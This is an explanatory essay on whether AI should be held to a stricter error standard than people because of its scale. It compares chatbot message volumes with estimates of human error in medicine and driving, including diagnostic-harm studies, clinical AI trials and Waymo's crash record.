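# Human error at the same volume as a baseline for AI

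## The volume argument and the comparison with people

The volume argument is that artificial intelligence should be held to a stricter standard than people because it works at a much larger scale. A popular chatbot answers more questions in a day than any person answers in a lifetime, so even a tiny failure rate produces a number of failures that looks unacceptable. Those who accept the argument conclude that AI must be more reliable than we require a doctor or a driver to be.

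People also make an enormous number of decisions, and many go wrong. Doctors miss diagnoses, drivers pull out in front of motorcycles, and juries convict innocent people. If a large total of failures counts against AI, it might count against humanity too, and then it is unclear what the objection to AI is.

The arithmetic is one line:

expected failures = number of decisions × failure rate

Suppose that a chatbot answers 2.5 billion messages a day and that one reply in a million does someone serious harm. That would mean 2,500 seriously harmful replies a day, or 912,500 a year. The volume is real, but the rate is invented for illustration, so the 2,500 is not an estimate of actual harm. The result is proportional to the rate, so one harmful reply in ten million would mean 250 a day, and one in a hundred thousand would mean 25,000.

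A human adviser who answered 25 questions a day with the same rate of one harmful answer in a million would give a harmful answer on average once every 40,000 working days, or about 110 years without a day off. The adviser would very probably retire without ever giving one, while the chatbot, with the same error rate, would do serious harm about a hundred times an hour.

In this argument, the stricter standard comes from dividing a fixed limit on failures by the number of messages. If society tolerates ten seriously harmful replies a day from one system, a system that answers 2.5 billion messages a day can fail at most once in 250 million. The adviser, at 25 answers a day, could give harmful answers two times in five and stay within the same limit.

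### How many messages there are

The figure of 2.5 billion daily messages comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*, a spokesperson confirmed it, and about 330 million of those messages came from the United States. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a digest from the United Nations University, dates the figure to mid-2025 and converts it to roughly 29,000 messages a second, from more than 700 million weekly users. Other counts from those months are a little higher. The Harvard Gazette (2025) gave 2.6 billion, and an August 2025 CNBC report, relayed in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, gave more than three billion.

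The user count has grown considerably since. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, told the newsletter Big Technology in November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. ChatGPT had gained the last 200 million in about 60 days.

A message total for the same date is harder to find, but it can be roughly estimated in two ways. The first uses messages per user. In mid-2025 each weekly user sent about 3.6 messages a day on average, and at that rate 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day. The rate may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, though an influx of new users lowers the average. The second estimate uses web searches. Fry said that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth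 as many search-like queries as Google. BGR gives Google five trillion searches a year, and a fifth of that is about 2.7 billion a day, before counting requests for writing or code. The Google figure is more than a year old, so this is only a rough check. Still, both estimates suggest that 2.5 billion is now too low. They also leave out other chatbots, such as Google's Gemini, which had 950 million monthly users in mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*.

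### What the formula counts

A chatbot message is different from a decision, which Vohs and Luce (2018), in *Judgment and Decision Making*, define as taking one course of action and not others that were possible. The volume argument needs something narrower, a consequential decision, meaning one that can seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood if it is wrong. Few chatbot messages obviously qualify. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* sorts them into asking for information or advice (49%), getting the model to do a task (40%) and expressing thoughts or feelings (11%). A user who wants a cover letter cut to one page risks very little. Someone who asks whether a chest pain can wait until Monday risks serious harm, but still chooses whether to stay home or call an ambulance. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study behind those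 percentages, accordingly attribute much of the tool's economic value to "decision support".

The mismatch can also run the other way. An AI agent, which carries out a task by itself over many steps, may make hundreds of decisions in response to a single message. The number of consequential decisions behind 2.5 billion messages is therefore unknown, and a small change in the counting rule can change the estimate greatly. Fry's comparison with Google depends on such a rule, which counts a question as a search if it sends ChatGPT to the web. Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that traffic data gives a different result.

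Errors also differ from harms, since an error is a wrong decision and a harm is damage to somebody. Most errors cause no harm, because the stakes are trivial or someone notices in time. A harm can also follow from a decision that was right on the evidence, as when a patient reacts badly to a drug that any competent doctor would have prescribed. The two rates can differ greatly. In July 2025, by UNU's account, good interactions with ChatGPT outnumbered bad ones by a little over four to one, so close to a fifth of the rated interactions were bad. But these ratings measure user satisfaction and are almost no guide to injury. If dangerous advice delighted a user, the interaction would count as good. The formula therefore can't turn an error rate into a number of injured people without an estimate of how often errors cause injury.

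The error rate is the share of decisions of a stated type that are wrong. Total error is the number of wrong decisions of that type in a stated period, which is the rate times the volume. A clinic that gets 1% of 1,000 decisions wrong makes 10 errors, and a program that gets 0.01% of ten million wrong makes 1,000. The program makes a hundred times as many errors as the clinic, at a hundredth of the rate. If the clinic's staff made all ten million decisions at the same error rate as before, they would make 100,000 errors. The volume argument relies on totals, but a patient choosing between the clinic and the program would care about the rate.

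Finally, the formula yields an average, which can hide a worst case. A mean of 2,500 harmful replies a day could describe a year with about 2,500 every day, or a year with 912,500 on one day and none on the other 364. Which is more likely depends on whether the failures are correlated. Averaging over kinds of message can also hide a higher risk in one kind. According to UNU, relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of messages, or about 48 million a day. If all 2,500 hypothetical harmful replies were replies to these messages, the risk per message would be about one in 19,000, some fifty times the headline rate.

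### What a fair comparison requires

Anyone who claims that AI makes too many errors, or that people would make just as many, needs a human baseline. This baseline is the errors people would make if they made the same number of the same decisions under the same conditions.

A comparison of human and AI error rates must first match the type of decision, since the error rate for reading X-rays can't be used to estimate the rate for granting bail. It must also match difficulty, which is easier to overlook. For example, a hospital might give its routine scans to a program and the hard ones to its radiologists. If the program misreads 2% of the routine scans and the radiologists misread 10% of the hard ones, the hospital's records will show the program making errors at a fifth of the radiologists' rate, even if the radiologists would misread only 1% of the routine scans, half as many as the program.

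Severity has to match because a total counts every error equally, and a thousand misspelled names are not as serious as one missed case of meningitis. The period has to match as well, since a daily count for a machine cannot be compared directly with an annual count for a profession. The date also matters because AI companies replace their models every few months. A failure rate from two years ago may describe a system that nobody uses any more, whereas a human error rate of the same age is probably still about right.

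For some work, such as driving and much of medicine, the baseline is close to a measurement, because people already do the same job and somebody keeps records. For chat it is mostly a thought experiment. If a person could answer each message in one minute, answering 2.5 billion messages a day would take about 42 million hours of work, or more than five million people on eight-hour shifts. Nobody would have hired that many people, so most users would otherwise have searched the web, asked a friend or gone without an answer, and the errors that follow from going without an answer leave no record.

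### Counting human decisions

Defenders of AI often reply that people also make billions of decisions a day. This is very likely true, but the number most often cited to support it is worthless.

That number is 35,000 decisions per person per day. Joyful Public Speaking's *Do we really make 35,000 'remotely conscious' decisions per day?* (2022) found it without a reference in a 2022 self-help book, and also in a 2018 *Psychology Today* article that linked to an essay on leadership, Hoomans's *35,000 Decisions* (2015). Hoomans credited "various internet sources", cited a 2013 book on decision-making, and granted that the number may sound absurd. March Ho's *Do people make 35000 decisions a day* (2016), a question on a forum for checking popular claims, called the figure "widely parroted but never sourced". The question drew comments but no answer, and one commenter thought it couldn't be answered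 without a coherent definition of a decision. Curb's *Decisions, Decisions* (2019) attributed the figure to researchers at Cornell University.

The Cornell researchers, Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal, studied only decisions about food. Hoomans cites their figure of 226.7 food decisions a day right beside the 35,000, which may be how the two became confused. The food figure is also doubtful. Max Planck Society's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* (2025) explains where it came from. Wansink and Sobal asked 154 people how many decisions they made a day about eating and drinking, and the average answer was 14.4. They then asked the same people about a typical meal, with separate questions on when, what, how much, where and with whom, and multiplied the answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a day to get 226.7. They attributed the almost sixteenfold difference to decisions people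 make without noticing. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development attribute it to the subadditivity effect, the tendency to give higher estimates when a question is split into specific parts.

A person who made 35,000 decisions a day would make one every two and a half seconds around the clock. Surveys that ask people how many decisions they make get far lower numbers. A survey of 2,000 British adults for a Nintendo puzzle game, reported in HuffPost UK's *How to be a better decision maker*, found 27 a day, and an American survey reported in Scripps News' *Americans second-guess 41% of their daily decisions, survey finds* found about 50. Hoomans's essay also uses the British survey for its claim that people come to regret 143,262 decisions in a lifetime, which is about four days' worth at 35,000 a day. Vohs and Luce, who know the research, say only "hundreds, perhaps thousands".

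None of this undermines the claim about billions. If all eight billion people on Earth made 27 decisions a day, the lowest count for British adults, the total would be 216 billion. If one in a hundred of those could seriously hurt someone, people would make about two billion consequential decisions a day, which is the same order of magnitude as ChatGPT's messages. But the one in a hundred is invented, as is the chatbot's one in a million. The surveys include trivial decisions, such as whether to make a cup of tea, while research on weighty choices leaves out routine decisions that can kill. *An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023) sorts such choices into 9 categories and 58 types, but a driver's decision to pull out at a junction would not count as a big life decision. A usable human total has to come from records of particular kinds of decision that count both the decisions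 and the mistakes.

### The parity reply

According to the parity reply, people who made the same decisions as AI, and as many of them, would make at least as many errors, so volume alone cannot count against AI.

To reject human error at the same volume as a baseline for AI, a critic needs to identify a difference that would still call for different treatment if AI and people had equal error rates and equal totals. Critics have proposed three: correlation, because copies of one model can all fail together; accountability, because there may be no person who can fairly answer for a machine's error; and reach, because one system, or one change to it, can affect millions of people.

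## How much harm human error does in medicine

Medicine is a good place to start measuring human error because clinicians make many consequential decisions and someone usually records the outcomes. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery et al., 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after clinicians miss a dangerous disease or diagnose it late. About 371,000 of them die, and the other 424,000 survive with a permanent injury such as blindness, brain damage or the loss of a limb.

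That is about 2,200 people a day, close to the hypothetical chatbot's 2,500 harmful replies. But the misdiagnosis figure is a serious estimate, and it covers only one type of error in one country.

### Where the 795,000 comes from

No register of misdiagnoses exists, so the researchers estimated the number of people seriously harmed. For each dangerous disease, they multiplied the number of people who get it by the share who go undiagnosed at first and are then seriously harmed.

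They started with three groups of disease that cause most of the serious harm from misdiagnosis: vascular events such as strokes and heart attacks, infections such as sepsis, and cancers. They used hospital discharge records from 2012 to 2014 and cancer registries to estimate that there were about 6.0 million vascular events, 6.2 million infections and 1.5 million cancers a year, or 13.7 million in all.

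The error rates came from earlier clinical studies. About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year, for example, and clinicians miss 17.5% of these strokes or recognise them late, which makes about 166,000 errors. About 94,000 people, or 9.8% of all stroke patients, die or become disabled after such an error. The error rate is only 1.5% for heart attacks but 62.1% for spinal abscesses, which are rare and easily mistaken for ordinary back pain. Across all 13.7 million cases, the average rate was 11.1% for errors and 4.4% for serious harm.

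The last step covers every other disease. Clinical studies suggested that the three groups account for 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis, so the researchers divided by 0.758:

13.7 million × 4.4% ≈ 603,000 people seriously harmed

603,000 ÷ 0.758 ≈ 795,000

Most of these inputs are uncertain. In simulations that varied the rates within plausible limits, the total ranged from 598,000 to 1,023,000. The main analysis counted a disease if it was first or second on the list of diagnoses for a hospital stay. Counting only the first diagnosis lowered the total to 549,000, or about 1,500 people a day.

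The harm rates are probably the weakest part of the estimate. Few studies of a particular disease record what happened to patients who were diagnosed late, so the team took a general rate from five studies that together covered 1,216 errors and 374 serious harms. They then adjusted it for each disease using data from malpractice claims. The error rates can also change a lot. *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms*, a 2020 paper by the same group (Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues), put the error rate for stroke at 8.7%, and a later review of the evidence doubled it. With the old rate and the same harm per missed stroke, the national total would be at least 60,000 lower.

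The estimate covers only missed and delayed diagnoses. It excludes people treated for a disease they didn't have and people harmed by unnecessary tests, botched operations or wrong doses.

In another respect, the figure may be too high as a measure of what better doctors could prevent. It counts patients who had a late diagnosis and then suffered serious harm from the disease. Some of them would have died anyway, and the researchers say the preventable share is uncertain. The 371,000 deaths in the figure amount to about 14% of all American deaths in 2014, which is a lot to attribute to avoidable mistakes.

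The risk to any one patient is small. Americans make more than a billion healthcare visits a year, so serious harm from misdiagnosis follows fewer than one visit in a thousand, and Newman-Toker and colleagues tell patients not to panic. As in the volume argument about AI, a low rate multiplied by a billion visits gives a large total. To harm as many people, a chatbot with 2.5 billion messages a day would need to do serious harm in about one message per 1.1 million. The two rates don't show how safe a chatbot is relative to a doctor, because someone who visits a doctor is far more likely to be ill than someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter.

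### Why counts of medical deaths disagree

Estimates of deaths from medical error in American hospitals differ by more than a factor of ten. The best-known range, 44,000 to 98,000 a year, comes from *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine. The institute extrapolated it from two studies of hospital records, one from 1984 and one from 1992. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) found good support in those studies for the number of patients injured by medical care, but weaker support for the claim that about half of the injuries were preventable.

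In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) put the figure much higher, at 251,454 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States. They averaged four earlier estimates, three of which were based on very few deaths. In one, reviewers found nine deaths among 795 patients at three hospitals, a rate of 1.13%. That rate gives about 400,000 deaths a year when applied to all 35.4 million hospital admissions in 2013. The other two were based on 12 and 14 deaths. The fourth estimate came from HealthGrades, a company that sells ratings of hospital quality.

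Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) argued in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that the result is very likely wrong. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so the result would mean that error kills more than a third of them. They also objected to the extrapolation, because one of the four estimates came from a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. The most common reason for an American hospital stay is the birth of a baby, and newborns and their mothers are much less likely to die than elderly patients, but the calculation applies the same risk to them.

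Makary and Daniel thought their figure was too low, if anything, because hospital records don't show every error and the studies left out deaths at home and in nursing homes. Shojania and Dixon-Woods replied that adding up the deaths from every kind of error overstates the total, because one patient may suffer a late diagnosis, a wrong dose and a poor choice of treatment, and the same death is then counted more than once.

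A more direct method is to examine hospital deaths and judge which ones good care would have prevented. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies in which doctors had reviewed the records of 12,503 patients who died in hospital. The reviewers judged 3.1% of the deaths preventable. At that rate, the United States would have about 22,165 preventable hospital deaths a year, no more than about 7,150 of them among patients who could otherwise have expected to live longer than three months.

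| Estimate | What it counts | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine (1999) | Deaths from preventable error in US hospitals | 44,000–98,000 |
| Makary and Daniel | Deaths from medical error in US hospitals | 251,454 |
| Rodwin and colleagues | US hospital deaths that were probably preventable | 22,165 |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues | US deaths after a missed or late diagnosis, in any setting | 371,000 |

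Much of the disagreement is about what it means for an error to cause a death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods describe a patient in intensive care whose organs are failing from sepsis. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic that the patient is known to be allergic to, and the patient gets a rash. The doctor changes the drug, and a week later the patient dies of organ failure. The error probably didn't cause the death. The studies that Makary and Daniel averaged had no clear method for separating such cases from fatal errors. It is also hard to separate them statistically, because the sickest patients stay in hospital longest and so have the most chances to suffer an error. In one analysis, patients who caught the gut infection *Clostridium difficile* already had an 8.0% risk of dying from their other conditions, compared with 1.8% for those who never caught it.

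Whether a death was preventable is also a matter of judgment. The studies that Rodwin and colleagues pooled counted a death as preventable if reviewers thought it more than 50% likely that better care would have prevented it. A death with a 60% chance of prevention therefore counts fully, while one with a 40% chance doesn't count at all. Reviewers often disagree about whether a death was preventable. Three studies reported agreement on a common scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and their scores were between 0.40 and 0.49. Reviewers also know that the patient died, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was.

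These reviews can miss errors too. A disease that nobody noticed won't be in the patient's notes, and American hospitals now do few of the autopsies that might reveal it. Shojania estimates that about 5% of deaths in American hospitals involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome had it been made, which would be around 35,000 deaths a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues attribute about 105,000 hospital deaths a year to misdiagnosis, almost five times Rodwin's total for errors of every kind. So the inclusion of clinics and emergency departments in one of the two estimates explains only part of the difference between them.

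The most credible estimate of hospital deaths that better care would probably have prevented seems to be in the low tens of thousands a year, not Makary and Daniel's quarter of a million. The 795,000 figure is a broader estimate of how many people come to serious harm after a misdiagnosis. Even 22,165 deaths a year is about 61 a day.

Comparing these totals with harm from AI requires the same counting rule for both. For example, a loose rule would count every patient who died after following bad advice from a chatbot, while a strict rule would count only those whom good advice would probably have saved. Applying the loose rule to AI and the strict rule to doctors could make AI look ten times as dangerous as doctors when it was no worse.

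### AI working alone

Giving AI and clinicians the same cases avoids most of these problems. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One proposes diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the diagnosis the others favour. The researchers gave the system 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed about 83% correctly, compared with about 36% for doctors who were free to look things up, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

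One patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and loose teeth to the patient's stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

This study tested AI alone and found a very large gap. But it was a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), and the doctors were generalists. The journal publishes such cases because they are unusually hard, and in practice a generalist would often refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors' 64% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often doctors err in ordinary practice. For the dangerous diseases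 in Newman-Toker's estimate, the error rate is 11.1%.

Diagnosis also seems to be what AI does best. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better at choosing between treatments. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested recent models on different stages of cancer care and found that results varied widely by model and task. GPT-5.6-Luna's rate for one type of scoring-rule violation was 2.8% in treatment decisions but 42.2% in follow-up care. One version of Qwen3.6 had a rate of 29.9% on the same treatment decisions. These results can't show whether the models are better or worse than oncologists, because that would require scoring oncologists on the same cases by the same rules.

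### AI with a clinician

The trials with real patients mostly measure the combined error rate of a clinician and an AI, because the clinician makes the final decision. They therefore provide limited evidence on the volume argument, which is most worrying when an AI's answer goes straight to a patient.

The largest of these trials concerns breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who were randomly divided into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. Because the women were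 assigned at random, neither group's radiologists had harder cases, which makes the control group a very good human baseline.

Screening missed 19.5% of cancers with AI and 26.2% without it, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer, so the improvement didn't come with more false alarms.

The result for the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, was less conclusive. These are cancers that screening didn't catch and that doctors diagnosed before the next round of screening, or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial did show what it was designed to show, that AI support was not more than 20% worse.

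The two results are consistent. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, so most of the improvement in detection came from finding extra cancers at screening. Finding more cancers raises the detection rate even if screening misses as many as before, and some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill. But the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in early growths that haven't spread into nearby tissue, so cancers that would never have caused illness are less likely to account for all of it.

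The uncertainty matters more at a larger scale. By the trial's best estimate, a country that screened a million women with AI support would have 210 fewer interval cancers. The confidence interval reported in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the result anywhere from 700 fewer to 280 more.

The largest clinical tests of language models have taken place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. AI Consult checks their notes while they work and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red warns of a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

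*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The figures imply that, by the reviewers' standards, roughly a third of visits without AI included a diagnostic error and more than half included a treatment error. Few of these errors seem to have done lasting damage. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 4.3% of those treated without AI said they weren't feeling better, against 3.8% of those treated with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was not randomised, and several of the researchers work for Penda, which runs the clinics, or for OpenAI, whose model GPT-4o powered the tool.

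Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at the same chain, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers of the notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. The researchers concluded that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

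Some clinicians are sure the AI tool helped. One, Njeri, told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* about an infant with a heart murmur that she "would have missed on any other day". She credited the tool, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. In a trial where treatment fails for only one patient in fifty, a few patients helped this way would hardly change the average failure rate.

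The trial found no patient whom the tool had seriously harmed. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the AI. But a panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 that were plainly so. Clinical officers who used the tool also identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, 50% against 54% in the other group. With so many outcomes measured in one trial, that difference could be due to chance.

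The review of alerts is the only part of the trial that measured the AI's own errors, and it found an error rate of 4.2% among the most urgent warnings. Clinicians were free to reject bad advice, but they did not reliably distinguish it from good advice. They followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their choice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. Since more than nine in ten alerts gave safe advice, much of the advice clinicians did not follow was probably worth following.

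## How much harm human drivers do, and how safe a machine must be

Unlike most of the medical trials, the crash record of driverless taxis measures the machine almost by itself. The human baseline is also more reliable for driving than for hospital care, because governments count both deaths and miles driven.

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's statement *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). That is about 3,200 a day. The 21% is the fall in deaths per head of population since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*.

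WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that 92% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60% of the vehicles. These countries therefore have nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as rich countries. Much of the difference must come from the roads, the vehicles, the number of people on foot or on motorcycles, and how soon an ambulance comes, since drivers there surely don't make eight times as many mistakes. Road deaths therefore measure much besides human error.

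An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Americans drove about 3.32 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. A newer NHTSA release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, at a rate of 1.02.

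Driving is very safe per mile. At one death per 91 million miles, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have to drive for about 7,500 years before the expected number of deaths reached one. But the country drives so many miles that 100 people die on its roads each day. A difference of 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles, far too small for any driver to notice, would change the number of deaths by about 330 a year.

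The rate also changes from year to year. It rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, when Americans drove about a tenth less during the pandemic but about 2,650 more died in crashes. It didn't return to its 2019 level until 2025.

### What the 94% figure measures

The NHTSA survey behind the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes did not measure causes. Advocates of driverless cars often repeat the claim, which suggests that a machine without human failings could prevent nearly all crashes.

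NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2018) covers 5,470 crashes whose scenes investigators visited between 2005 and 2007, a sample representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, they normally picked one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. It is often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and the rest were unknown. Among the drivers' critical reasons, 41% were failures to notice something and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap.

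Suppose traffic lights make cars queue just past a blind bend, and a driver glances at a phone and hits the last car. The glance is the last failure before the crash, so investigators would assign the critical reason to the driver rather than to the bend. Under this rule, road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. Investigators also inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed most internal faults. The survey left out every crash between midnight and 6 a.m. The agency wrote that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as a finding of fault.

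The warning had little effect. Stanford CIS (2013) traced an earlier version of the claim, 93%, to the survey's 2008 report, which included the totals needed to calculate the percentage but omitted the percentage itself, probably on purpose. In January 2022, the section of NHTSA's website on the promise of automated vehicles still attributed 94% of serious crashes to human error. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates crashes, called this misleading and wanted the government to drop it, according to Automotive Fleet's *Nation’s Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat* (2022). Days later, the Department of Transportation adopted a strategy that considers the whole road system and not just the driver, according to an interview with Homendy in Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

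Careful people repeat the claim too. Kalra and Paddock write in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that human errors cause more than 90% of crashes. Someone who wanted Maine to abolish vehicle inspections gave the state legislature NHTSA's brief as evidence that vehicle faults hardly matter.

The 94% figure is a share of crashes. Most lapses of attention end with nobody hurt, so the survey can't show how often drivers make mistakes. It also can't show that a machine would have done better. A fair test has to count crashes by people and by machines over the same distance, whatever the cause.

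### Waymo's record on city streets

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, at a rate of 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. That works out to about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020.

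The human rate comes from police records and mileage data for the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, the analysts gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They counted every crash that injured anyone involved, regardless of fault.

They also raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. That percentage is a national estimate and may not fit these cities, but without the adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Time of day is a harder problem, because driving late at night is riskier and the mileage data don't allow a correction for it.

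Waymo's advantage varies from city to city, mostly because the human crash rate does. People have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The company doesn't publish who was at fault.

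Waymo did this analysis itself and stands to gain from a favorable result. But federal rules require it to report the crashes, anyone can download the data, and a scientific journal peer-reviewed the methods.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published an independent comparison in July 2026. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and bumps too minor for a person to report to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

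The results for single cities agree less well. IIHS found an advantage of only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where it had little data, Waymo's cars did 4% worse than people. In Waymo's analysis, San Francisco shows the largest advantage, at 90%. The two analyses cover different years, and the IIHS city figures include all reportable crashes while Waymo's include only those with injuries. Even so, the gap is wide enough that relying on the figure for any one city would be unwise.

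IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record is therefore strong evidence about safety on those roads, but very little evidence about safety elsewhere, such as on a country road in snow.

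### Why deaths are harder to judge

Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but a calculation by Kalra and Paddock shows why 271 million miles may be too few to compare deaths, which are much rarer.

Suppose that a car has the same small chance F of a fatal failure in every mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. If a car as dangerous as a human driver would very probably have killed someone by now, and this car hasn't, then it is probably less dangerous. For 95% confidence, the chance that a car with the human death rate would have a clean record must be no more than 5%:

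Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R)

The calculation used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance grows as people drive more safely, and is about 294 million miles at the rate for early 2026.

That distance assumes no deaths. By the same method, one death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to nearly 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to measure a death rate as low as the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

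Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance they would need to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. At the national rate, about three people would have died over that distance with human drivers, so even a record of no deaths would be borderline evidence. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for its cars, because it includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles.

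The company does publish data on crashes in which someone died or was seriously injured. Its cars had about three, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. The cars are therefore unlikely to be avoiding minor crashes but often having terrible ones. If deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries, the cars have probably already saved lives.

That assumption is plausible, since the software doesn't drive drunk or distracted. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a company's simulation of its own software is fairly weak evidence, and the assumption would fail if the software's rare errors were unusually deadly.

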